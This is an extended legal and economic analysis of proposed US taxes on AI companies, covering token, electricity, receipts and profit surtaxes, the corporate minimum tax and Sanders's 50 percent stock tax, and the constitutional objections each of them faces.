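The Constitution's Export Clause also provides that "no tax or duty shall be laid on articles exported from any ...". American AI companies sell to customers around the world. If a company's data center in Virginia answers a query from a customer in Paris, the company could argue that the clause bars a tax on the sale.

The Export Clause bars even general taxes when they fall on exports. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), IBM had bought insurance from foreign insurers for products it shipped to its foreign subsidiaries. Congress taxed the premiums on such policies whether or not they covered exports, and the government argued that the clause forbade only taxes that singled exports out. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to two, and IBM recovered the tax on insurance for its export shipments. The Court noted,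 however, that the clause does not exempt goods and services from ordinary taxes before they enter the export process.

Two older cases show where that process begins. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), a manufacturer had to pay a tax on making cheese even though he made it to fill an export contract. In *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), the government could not tax the sale of baseball equipment that Spalding had delivered to a ship bound for Venezuela. Salinas's electricity tax resembles the cheese tax, since the data center uses the power before any answer leaves the country. Casar's revenue tax is closer to the tax on selling baseball equipment, at least for foreign customers.

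Whether the baseball case would help an AI company depends on what counts as an "article", and the Supreme Court has not decided whether text sent over a cable does. The services its decisions protect, such as insurance, are closely tied to shipping goods, unlike a service sold for its own sake. An AI company that won would probably recover only the tax on its foreign sales, as IBM recovered the tax on its insurance premiums, and the rest of the tax would stand. Congress could avoid the dispute by exempting those sales, but it would lose some revenue.

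Chips are plainly articles, so the export fee on Ramzanali's list faces a more serious obstacle. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on exports even though it applied to the shipping documents, not the goods.

### When a tax singles out speakers

A tax on tokens raises a free speech question because most of the tokens that people buy end up as text. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed the tax, and one of them, the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company, paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court held in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) that the tax violated the First Amendment because the state had singled out the press and, within the press, a few large papers.

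An AI company could compare tokens to ink, because Casar's tax would fall on a special ingredient of a product made of words and only large companies would pay it. But businesses also use tokens to write software and sort invoices, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

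The government could rely on *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991) to defend a token tax. Arkansas had extended its general sales tax to cable television while exempting newspapers and magazines. The Supreme Court upheld the tax because it reached about 100 cable systems, applied to many other goods and services, and did not depend on what the cable companies showed. It held that a state may tax one medium and not another, unless the tax is aimed at particular ideas or threatens to suppress them. A token tax is narrower than the Arkansas tax because it is not part of a general sales tax, but it does not depend on content either, which was the more important point in *Leathers*.

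The most recent test comes from Maryland, which in 2021 became the first state to tax digital advertising. The tax applied to companies with more than $100 million in global annual revenue, at rates from 2.5 to 10 percent depending on that revenue, according to Conduit Street's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down “Pass-Through” Ban in Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax* (2025). On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock and ordered refunds of the tax they had paid for 2022. The court found that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the dormant Commerce Clause and due process, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026).

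The first two of these grounds would not apply to a federal tax. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a federal statute restricting state and local taxes on internet commerce, and the dormant Commerce Clause is a judge-made limit on how states may burden trade with one another. The objection to rates based on global revenue also arose from limits on a state's power to tax business done elsewhere. The free speech ground differs because the First Amendment also binds Congress. In Peacock's case, the court held that Maryland had violated the amendment by exempting certain broadcast and news media companies from a tax that applied to Peacock's advertising, as CalTax reported in *Court Strikes Down Maryland's Digital Advertising Tax* (2026).

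The ruling comes from a low-level state tribunal, and the state had 30 days to appeal, so its reasoning may not last. Still, it suggests that exemptions are the riskiest part of a token tax. Casar's bill would exclude some research and nonprofit uses, according to PRIA. Those exclusions depend on the purpose of the work, so they are easier to defend than an exemption for news organizations would be. Salinas's tax has little to do with speech, since every data center above the size limit pays the same rate for its power.

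Maryland also lost an earlier case over a rule that let companies raise their prices to cover the advertising tax but barred them from listing it as a separate charge on the bill. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in August 2025. Judge Julius Richardson wrote that "complaining about taxes remains a grand American political tradition", as Accounting Today reported in *Court strikes down ban on disclosing Maryland digital ad tax*. Congress would face the same obstacle if it tried to stop AI companies from listing a federal token tax on their invoices.

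### What the taxes would raise and who would pay

A data center that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, its operator would owe $87.6 million under Salinas's bill. In Virginia, the operator would also owe about $96 million in state tax, for a total of about $184 million. Actual bills would be lower, because few centers run at full power all year. At 80 percent of capacity, the federal tax would be about $70 million.

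Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas projects her tax would raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, about what 20 one-gigawatt data centers would use running at full power all year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that all American data centers used the same amount in 2023. Companies have built many more since, so the revenue projection is probably too low.

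Even a larger sum would come at least partly from people other than the founders, because the company that owes an excise can raise its prices. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a token tax falls on every user and that its cost can spread across the economy, because businesses use AI to produce other things. How much customers pay depends on how easily they can switch to an untaxed service or do without one. Whether a company can pass the tax on does not affect the tax's constitutional category. In *Nicol*, the Court rejected the challengers' argument that their tax was direct because sellers could not pass it on.

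Suppose instead that the company absorbs the whole tax. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion of stock owns a little over 1 percent of the company. Her share of the $87.6 million annual tax on a 1-gigawatt center would be about $1 million, or 0.005 percent of her stake. A 1 percent tax on that stake would cost her $200 million, more than twice the electricity tax on the entire center. An excise also doesn't depend on how a company's ownership is divided, so an employee with $50,000 of shares would bear the same percentage as the founder.

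The Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low rates on broad tax bases, opposes these taxes. Its president and a colleague, Bunn and Muresiano (2026), argue in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that a tax on tokens or computing would penalize companies for adopting a new technology when the job losses used to justify the tax are still speculative. They think existing taxes are sufficient. AI companies will owe tax on their profits once they have any, shareholders will owe capital gains tax when they sell, and data centers already pay property tax, which helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower the tax burden on residents in 2025. Their colleagues Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) add in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that new federal taxes on data centers could drive investment abroad.

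Supporters reply that the tax system is already tilted against workers. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, so revenue could fall even as the economy grew if AI shifted income from wages to capital. He also argues that taxes can make data centers bear the costs they impose on their neighbors, which is a reason to tax electricity even if nobody loses a job. The computer scientist Serena Booth says in the press release from Casar's office that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job loss are wrong. That is only partly true, because the tax depends on AI sales and usage, and its lowest rates apply even at full employment.

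The Tax Foundation's objection is stronger against a tax on computing than against one on electricity, where the harm to neighbors is easier to identify. Its confidence in the capital gains tax is less convincing, since a founder who never sells never owes it. Gordon and Patel are also skeptical of a special AI tax. They point out that it cannot both raise a lot of money and greatly reduce use. They would rather strengthen taxes on income from capital, where they expect most of AI's gains to go.

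## Surtaxes on the income of AI companies

The federal government already taxes income from capital through the corporate income tax, which is 21 percent of taxable profit. Few lawyers think the Constitution forbids that tax. A surtax, meaning an extra rate on top of it, would rest on the same authority whether Congress applied it to every company or only to AI developers. Finding profit to tax would be harder, because the leading developers report losses or small profits, and the big technology companies that rent computing to them use deductions and credits to eliminate most of their tax.

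### Two grounds for taxing corporate profit

In 1909, fourteen years after *Pollock*, Congress taxed corporate profits without apportionment. The law imposed a "special excise tax" on doing business as a corporation, equal to 1 percent of net income above $5,000 a year. Challengers argued that this was the tax struck down in *Pollock* under another name, since many companies drew income from land, bonds and other property.

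The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the 1909 federal corporate tax in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911). Justice William Day wrote that Congress had taxed the privilege of doing business as a corporation, which has advantages that a partnership lacks. A corporation can outlive its owners, who can sell their shares and generally aren't liable for its debts. A company that did no business owed nothing, and income was used only to measure the value of the privilege. The tax could therefore count interest on municipal bonds, which Congress was not allowed to tax directly.

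The 1909 corporate excise tax applied only to companies that were doing business. In *McCoach v. Minehill* (1913), the Supreme Court held that a railway company did not owe the tax because it had leased its line to another operator and merely passed the rent and some dividends on to its shareholders. An AI developer might try to avoid a similar tax by moving its models into a company that only collects license fees.

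Congress no longer needs to treat a corporate income tax as an excise, because the Sixteenth Amendment lets it tax corporate income as income. In *Stratton's Independence, Ltd. v. Howbert* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court still described the 1909 tax as an excise because Congress had enacted it before the amendment. The modern corporate tax can therefore be upheld as either an income tax or an excise, and a challenger would have to defeat both grounds.

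The size of the rate is not a constitutional question either. The companies in *Flint* warned that a power to tax is a power to destroy. Justice Day replied that courts cannot block a lawful tax because of what it might lead to, and that the remedy lies with voters. The corporate rate was 35 percent until the 2017 tax law cut it to 21 percent.

### Anthropic's profit and its receipts

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A 10-point surtax on its operating income would have raised nothing because it had an operating loss of $567 million, while a 1 percent tax on its receipts would have raised $170 million.

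The second quarter was better, with an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. Taxed on its own, that quarter would have yielded $97 million from the surtax and $116 million from the receipts tax. But companies calculate profit tax annually, so the later loss would have canceled more than half of the earlier profit.

The loss also depends on what the company may subtract. Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to computing bought on expensive short-term contracts, but its costs also included $2 billion of noncash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its margin was 15 percent, or about $2.5 billion. A 10-point surtax on that amount would raise about $250 million. Congress could define the base this way, since Day wrote in *Flint* that rules on deductions stand unless they are purely arbitrary. The argument against doing so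 is that pay in shares is a real cost, which other shareholders bear when their stakes shrink.

Deductions for stock pay could be even larger in future years. A company can generally deduct the gain its workers make when they exercise options. At Anthropic's first closing price, that gain would be about $94 a share. If employees exercised every option and all their other awards vested at that price, the deductions could reach about $270 billion, roughly four times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The real figure would be lower because some options carry no deduction. The Treasury would not lose revenue overall, because employees owe tax on the same gains at rates of up to 37 percent while the company saves 21 percent. But a surtax on the company's profit might collect little for years.

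A company can carry unused losses forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a later year. If Anthropic earned $20 billion in a year when it used such losses, it might pay tax on only $4 billion. The 10-point surtax would then raise $400 million instead of $2 billion, unless Congress barred companies from deducting old losses when calculating the surtax.

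A tax on receipts avoids all this and has precedent. The 1898 law that taxed James Nicol's sale of oats also charged sugar refiners, oil refiners and pipeline companies a quarter of 1 percent of their gross receipts above $250,000. In *Spreckels Sugar Refining Co. v. McClain* (1904), the Supreme Court held that this was an excise on carrying on the refining business and that receipts were used only to calculate the amount.

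The company also disputed which receipts counted. It owned three wharves on the Delaware River and charged the ships that docked there, nearly all of which were bringing its own raw sugar. The Court counted those fees but left out bank interest and dividends, because the statute covered only receipts from the business of refining. A tax on "AI receipts" would raise the same issue at Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If Congress wanted to tax the interest, it could count income from all sources, as it did in 1909.

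Casar's 3 percent tax on AI revenue is the kind of tax at issue in *Spreckels*, and would have cost Anthropic up to $510 million for the quarter. The objection to such a tax is that it applies whether or not a company can afford it. Even a 1 percent tax would have widened Anthropic's loss to $737 million, and it would take half the profit of a company that keeps 2 cents of each dollar in sales. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere. His warning applies more to a tax on receipts than to one on profit, because a company that is still losing money would owe only the receipts tax.

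### Why the profitable companies pay so little

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have large profits. In *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favors higher corporate taxes, compares the federal income tax that companies report with their US profit before tax. The table shows its results, with the dollar amounts of tax calculated from the rates.

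| Company | US profit | Federal tax rate | Federal tax | Saved through faster depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | $11.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | $2.5 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | $1.2 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion |

The figures are for 2025, except Microsoft's, which cover its fiscal year 2026 (Gardner 2026, *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate*). Gardner attributes two-thirds of Microsoft's tax breaks to depreciation. Amazon's tax bill was $9 billion in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Find Profitable Corporations Paid Little or No Federal Income Tax*.

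Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers that will last five years. It reports a cost of $2 billion a year to investors. Under "bonus depreciation", which Congress made permanent in 2025, it deducts the whole $10 billion from its taxable profit in the first year. That lowers its first tax bill by $1.68 billion compared with an even spread. In each of the next four years it has no deduction left for those servers, so it pays $420 million more, and the total tax is the same. But if the company buys more servers every year, new deductions keep offsetting the extra tax on earlier purchases. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, compare the result to an interest-free loan from the government.

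Other tax breaks differ by company. Meta's largest, at $12.6 billion, came from research costs. The 2017 law made companies spread these deductions over five years, and the 2025 law let them deduct new research costs immediately, along with the remaining costs they had been spreading. Meta's rate may rise once those catch-up deductions run out. ITEP's rates also leave out tax that companies have postponed and expect to pay later, so they measure what the Treasury receives now better than what it will eventually receive.

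A higher corporate rate alone would do little, as Amazon's taxes show. Amazon paid about $1.2 billion in tax after using $2.4 billion of research credits, so its tax before those credits was about $3.6 billion. At 21 percent, that implies taxable profit of very roughly $17 billion, against $89 billion reported to investors. Raising the rate to 28 percent, as President Biden proposed, would double Amazon's tax bill but leave it below 3 percent of reported profit.

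Changing the deductions would bring in more. Without its $12 billion saving from depreciation, Microsoft would have paid about 14 percent. Ramzanali lists one such option, which is to make data centers ineligible for federal tax preferences. Congress grants deductions and can withdraw them, so the constitutional risk is small. The main drawback is that companies would have less reason to invest. FACT Coalition's *Ireland, AI, and Microsoft's Vanishing Tax Bill* argues that companies take the deductions now and can easily book later AI profits in tax havens because the services are intangible.

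### The minimum tax on reported profit

Congress tried to limit such gaps in 2022 with the corporate alternative minimum tax. Corporations whose reported profits average more than $1 billion a year over three years must pay at least 15 percent of the profit they report to investors. Yet Amazon paid 1.4 percent. Wamhoff and Gardner explain that Congress let companies keep fast depreciation, the largest tax break many of them use, when calculating the minimum.

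The research deductions had no such exception at first. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* attributes a $16 billion charge against Meta's earnings to the minimum tax. In February 2026 the Treasury announced that companies could also subtract their amortized domestic research costs from book profit, as EY's *Additional interim CAMT guidance allows new AFSI adjustments* (2026) describes. Wamhoff and Gardner say the change violates the statute and may restore most of Meta's $16 billion. The Treasury planned to propose a full set of revised rules in late 2026 and complete them in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Treasury Plans More Preliminary Guidance on Book-Income Tax* (2026).

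Book profit can include gains on assets that a company has not sold, so the minimum tax might have tested the question that *Moore* left open, but Congress mostly prevented this. According to the IRS's *Additional Interim Guidance for the Application of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (2025), a company generally counts its shares in another corporation only through dividends and other amounts that enter its ordinary taxable income. For example, if Anthropic's share price doubles, Amazon and Google, which have both invested in it, owe no minimum tax on the gain until they sell. For other assets whose price changes affect book profit, such as cryptocurrency, the IRS lets a company choose to ignore unrealized gains and losses, as long as it does so for all such assets.

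That choice also covers debts, which could matter for Anthropic. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of the third-quarter charge came from the rising value of its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Book losses carry forward under the minimum tax. If Anthropic did not choose to ignore such changes in value, and no other rule removed the charge, the $94 billion paper loss could shelter the same amount of later profit and save the company up to $14.1 billion in tax. The Treasury has the power to write adjustments that might prevent this.

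If Congress repealed the exclusion and taxed the rise in value of Amazon's Anthropic shares at 15 percent, Amazon would argue that the gain is not income, and four justices in *Moore* would probably agree. The government could answer, citing *Flint*, that the tax falls on doing business as a corporation and that its measure may include things Congress could not tax directly. Amazon would reply that the 1909 law counted income a company had received, and that a measure consisting mostly of share-price gains amounts to a tax on the shares. The government's argument is respectable but untested. It would not work against a founder who holds Anthropic stock personally, because she is not doing business as a corporation.

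### Taxing unusually high profits

Congress has taxed profits it considered excessive during several wars. In 1918 it taxed profits above an 8 percent return on capital at rates of up to 80 percent, according to the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whom Tax Notes quoted when they called for a new version of the tax in 2020. Congress repealed the First World War taxes effective 1922 and imposed similar ones during the Second World War and the Korean War.

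An excess profits tax depends on how much capital a company has, because with more capital, more of its profit counts as normal. LaBelle Iron Works had bought ore lands for $190,000, and exploration later showed that they were worth more than $10 million. The company wrote up their value in its books and issued new shares in exchange for old ones. In *LaBelle Iron Works v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court held that the increase was not invested capital under the 1917 law, so a company could not use an unrealized gain to raise its allowance for normal profit.

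The same rule would decide what an AI company owed. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion in a year on $100 billion that investors have paid in. With an 8 percent allowance, $8 billion is normal profit and $22 billion is excess, so a 50 percent tax on the excess raises $11 billion. If the developer could instead count a market value of $1.75 trillion as its capital, the allowance would be $140 billion and it would owe no tax on excess profit.

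An excess-profits tax requires a profit, though, so it would have raised nothing from Anthropic's third quarter. Copying the windfall profits tax of 1980 wouldn't help either, because that tax, despite its name, was an excise based on the price of oil, and AI prices have been falling. Nolan notes that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

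### Attributing profits to large shareholders

Congress could also tax an AI company's owners on its profit, using the attribution doctrine that the Court approved in *Moore*. Someone who owned 5 percent of Alphabet would have $7.2 billion of its 2025 US profit added to her income. At the top rate of 37 percent, she would owe about $2.7 billion on that amount, even if Alphabet paid no dividend.

Alphabet already owes corporate tax, so taxing shareholders on its profit would tax that profit twice, which Kavanaugh declined to approve. Congress could exempt the profit attributed to shareholders from corporate tax, or give shareholders a credit for the tax the company paid. With a full credit for the 7.9 percent Alphabet paid, a shareholder would owe about 29 percent. A credit would remove most of the unfairness, but the Court has not decided whether it would remove the constitutional objection.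 Congress would also have to exclude the paper gains in Alphabet's books, which *Moore* did not cover.

A second problem is that the 10 percent ownership threshold in *Moore* would miss a founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock, so Congress would have to set a much lower one. That would strengthen Barrett's objection about shareholders who have little power over the income. A founder with a board seat could plausibly have such power, while an early employee with the same number of shares probably would not.

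Attribution may help the owner of a company that loses money. If Congress treated Anthropic like a partnership, the founder's share of the third-quarter operating loss would be about $6 million, which she might deduct from other income. Congress could prevent that by attributing profits but not losses.

### Singling out AI companies

The 1909 tax applied to corporations but exempted partnerships in the same trade. The challengers in *Flint* called this arbitrary, but Justice Day answered that the Constitution requires only geographic uniformity and that Congress may "select one calling and omit another". The tax in *Spreckels* was narrower, covering only pipeline companies and two kinds of refiner. These cases would readily support a surtax on companies that develop large AI models.

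The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process also limits arbitrary distinctions, but courts give Congress wide latitude in tax law and would probably accept a reason such as the cost of retraining displaced workers. The free speech objection to taxes aimed at a few publishers is more serious, though a surtax on profit affects the production of text less directly than a tax on tokens. The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial. A surtax that named Anthropic and OpenAI would invite a challenge on that ground, but Congress could avoid most of the risk by defining the taxed companies by what they do and how large they are.

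The definition would still be hard to apply. Anthropic sells little besides AI, but Alphabet uses the same data centers for search, advertising and its Gemini models. If the surtax applied only to Alphabet's AI profit, the company would have an incentive to assign as much of the cost of those data centers as it could to AI to reduce the tax.

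## The proposed 50 percent stock tax and the line between excise and direct tax

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would address the problem of separating Alphabet's AI profit from the rest by making Alphabet split off its AI business, which would then have to give the government half of its stock. A company can issue shares without profit or cash, so a stock tax would reach Anthropic even in a year of losses. Sanders calls the tax an excise. If a court decided that it is a tax on owning a company, Congress would have to apportion it, which would end the tax.

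### What the bill would do

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The bill counts four kinds of business as AI: large data centers built for AI, the chips and other equipment that go into them, AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and advanced robotics. The threshold depends on sales, so a company that loses money can still owe the tax. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $200 million in little more than a day. The tax has no phase-in, so a company with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its equity.

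Companies that mix AI with other work would have 90 days to separate the two. Afterward, the AI company could not run any other business, lend to one, invest in one, or share a director or officer with a company outside AI. No entity engaged in another business could hold the AI company. Read literally, that last rule would force Amazon and Google to give up their stakes in Anthropic, and it might stop an insurance company from owning a few shares. A company that missed the deadline would still owe the tax.

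The Treasury would put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. The president would nominate seven commissioners to run it, choosing from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allow. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders.

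The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, objects in *An End to AI Competition* that the government would sit on the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors. The Forum reasonably doubts that anyone could enforce that rule when every government director has the same list of goals.

### How many shares a company would issue

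The Treasury must hold 50 percent of all outstanding shares immediately after payment, and the company may pay only with newly issued shares. A company with 1,000 shares would therefore issue 1,000 more, and the Treasury would own 1,000 of 2,000. If the company issued only 500, as the phrase "50 percent tax" might suggest, the Treasury would own 500 of 1,500, or a third.

A company with *N* shares that must give the government a fraction *f* of itself has to issue *N* × *f* / (1 − *f*) new shares. If a company pays too little, the bill raises *f* from 50 to 60 percent, so a company with 1,000 shares would owe 1,500 new ones. A company with several classes of stock would issue new shares in each class in proportion, so at the 50 percent rate the fund would receive half the votes as well as half the value.

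Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so it would have to issue about 18 billion more and would receive nothing for them. If the company were still worth $1.75 trillion, the price of each share would fall from $97.17 to about $48.60, and a founder's $20 billion stake would be worth $10 billion. The loss would be larger if investors also valued the company less because they disliked the government's influence on its board.

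Sanders describes the tax as a one-time payment, but the bill also covers shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to employees. Whenever a worker turned an option into a share, the company would have to issue another share to the Treasury. Raising money from investors would also cost the existing private shareholders. Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $1 billion, and the company sells new shares for $100 million. After the matching issue, the fund owns half of a company worth $1.1 billion, so its stake rises from $500 million to $550 million. The new investors hold shares worth the $100 million they paid, and the earlier private shareholders' stake falls to $450 million because they have, in effect, given the fund half of the new money.

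The public's stake could also rise above half. If the company with 2,000 shares bought back 200 from private holders, the fund would own 1,000 of the remaining 1,800, or almost 56 percent, and would have outright control.

### The $7 trillion fund and the $1,000 payment

In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 each for about 340 million people, before the fund's running costs.

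The $7 trillion is harder to check. At a 50 percent rate, the taxed businesses would have to be worth $14 trillion. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth less than $1.5 trillion, based on Anthropic's closing price after its listing and the $1.2 trillion valuation that investors were discussing for OpenAI in September. Most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers and the AI arms of the big technology companies. The value of those AI arms is unknown because they don't trade separately.

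Funding the payments is a bigger difficulty. The bill authorizes payments of 5 percent of the fund's average market value, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and no payment may require the fund to sell shares. If the commission kept all the shares, the cash would have to come mostly from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to collect $350 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together reported about $414 billion of US profit before tax in their most recent full years. The commission could sell some shares each year, but that would shrink the public's stake.

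### The bill's status and the House's role

The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. He was still its only sponsor in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and there have been no reports of action since. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. President Trump could still veto it despite the new Democratic majority in the Senate, although Fortune (2026) reported that he has himself proposed direct government stakes in AI companies.

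Sanders's bill also began in the wrong chamber. The Origination Clause in Article I requires "all bills for raising revenue" to originate in the House of Representatives, though the Senate may amend them. When the Senate passes its own tax bill, the House usually sends it back. Senators can avoid this by adding their tax to a revenue bill that the House has already passed. The 1909 corporate tax became law this way, after the Senate substituted it for an inheritance tax in a House tariff bill. Challengers objected to the substitution in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.*, but the Supreme Court held that it was close enough to the subject of the original bill.

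Sanders could also argue that his proposal is not a revenue bill. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld a charge on convicted offenders against an Origination Clause challenge because Congress had created it to support a particular program, a fund for crime victims. Sanders's fund would pay for health care, education, housing and cash payments, which is much closer to paying for government in general, so attaching the tax to a House bill would be safer.

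### The case for an excise

The idea of an AI tax paid in shares comes from *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They proposed a one-time tax on developers of generative AI, paid in equity. It would reach companies without profits, and it would reach foreign investors because issuing new shares dilutes every existing shareholder. Bearer-Friend and Polcz left the rate to politicians but did not envision giving the government a controlling stake. Sanders's proposed rate of 50 percent would leave the government one share short of control.

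The tax professor Assaf Harpaz, reviewing the article in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, suggested that Bearer-Friend and Polcz say more about which firms would be liable and whether a US-only tax would hurt American competitiveness. Sanders's definitions largely settle which firms would be liable. His rules against moving abroad only partly address competitiveness, because they stop existing American companies from leaving but don't affect rivals that start overseas.

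The bill's own label is the weakest argument for classing Sanders's tax as an excise. The bill would place an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity" among the other excises in the tax code. But courts look at how a tax operates, and in 2012 Chief Justice Roberts upheld as a tax a payment that Congress had called a penalty. The bill's labels are also inconsistent, since another heading describes the same levy as a tax on AI "companies".

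A better argument for treating the tax as an excise is that only companies engaged in AI would owe it. The government would rely on *Flint*, which upheld a tax on the privilege of doing business as a corporation, with the amount based on income. It would argue that this tax falls on the activity of running a large AI business, and that the company's value fairly measures what that business is worth to its owners.

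Congress has measured an excise by the value of a company's equity before. In 1916 it enacted a yearly "special excise tax" on companies for doing business, set at 50 cents for each $1,000 of the value of their stock. In *Hecht v. Malley* (1924), the Supreme Court applied a later version to several Massachusetts trusts and treated it as a tax on carrying on business. The 1916 rate was 0.05 percent, a thousandth of what Sanders proposes, but the Court in *Flint* left the size of a rate to voters.

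The government could also argue that the tax is not a property tax because the company would pay it. A property tax normally falls on the property's owner, and a company does not own its shareholders' stock. The company would pay with shares that did not exist until the tax came due, so nobody could have owed the tax for owning them.

### The case for a direct tax

Challengers would first argue that the amount of the tax depends on ownership, since each company owes half the value of its stock. A company's activity determines only whether it owes the tax. If two companies each sold $1 billion of AI services a year, and investors valued one at $2 billion and the other at $200 billion, the first would owe stock worth $1 billion and the second stock worth $100 billion. If either company doubled its sales and its value stayed the same, its tax would not change.

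The tax would also be hard to avoid. The broker in *Thomas* could have avoided the tax by keeping his shares, but Sanders's tax applies to companies engaged in AI in any tax year that begins after December 31, 2025. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a developer that had sold $300 million of AI services in 2026 would apparently owe half its stock even if it had already shut down.

Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss from the tax. After paying, the company would have the same cash, computing contracts and models as before, but its existing shareholders would own half as much of it, each losing in proportion to their holding. Under *Nicol*, practical results matter more than form, and the result here is nearly the same as if the government had collected half of each shareholder's shares. Roberts's 2012 statement that taxes on personal property are direct would then become relevant.

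The tax's supporters have supplied evidence for its challengers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that their tax could "potentially" be an excise but concede that people would probably see it as a tax on property because of its economic effect. In a footnote, they expect billionaires to argue that the tax is direct and respond, relying on Glogower's history, that the scope of apportionment is far from certain. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Sanders told the Senate on June 1 that his tax would fall "not on the profits of the largest AI companies" but on their stock. Challengers would certainly quote the speech, though it would not bind a court.

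The challengers seem to have the better argument about the initial 50 percent. The government has to treat half of a company as the measure of a privilege, and neither the tax in *Flint* nor the 1916 tax came close to doing that. But no court has rejected an excise on business because its measure was too close to ownership.

### Comparisons with other taxes

For decades the federal government enriched uranium for power companies. In 1992, to pay for cleaning up the plants, Congress imposed a special assessment on utilities that had bought enriched uranium or enrichment services from the government before October 24 of that year. Union Electric, a Missouri utility, argued that the assessment was a direct tax on its uranium.

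The Federal Circuit disagreed in *Union Electric Company v. United States* (2004). It later explained that the tax effectively fell on each company's use of the government's enrichment services or, if the company had bought already enriched uranium, on that purchase. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Sanders could use *Union Electric* to answer the point about avoiding the tax. The utilities had made their purchases before Congress passed the law and could not avoid the tax, yet the court did not consider it direct. On the amount, however, the case favors his opponents. Congress divided the uranium bill among the utilities in proportion to the enrichment each had bought. Sanders's formula does not tie the tax to a company's use of AI in that way.

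The existing tax closest to the one in Sanders's bill is the 1 percent federal tax on share buybacks, which took effect in 2023. A listed company that buys back $10 billion of its shares and issues $4 billion of new ones in the same year owes 1 percent of the difference, or $60 million. The company pays, and the amount depends on the value of stock, as it would under Sanders's bill. But the buyback tax falls on a transaction that the company chose to make, so a company that buys back no shares owes nothing.

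By that comparison, the later part of Sanders's tax is safer than the first. A company would owe matching shares only if it decided to issue stock to workers or investors. Congress has taxed that decision before. The 1898 law in George Thomas's case also charged companies 5 cents for each $100 of new stock they issued. A court could therefore strike down the initial 50 percent and uphold the tax on new issues. Oddly, new companies would then gradually come under public ownership while existing shareholders kept most of what they have.

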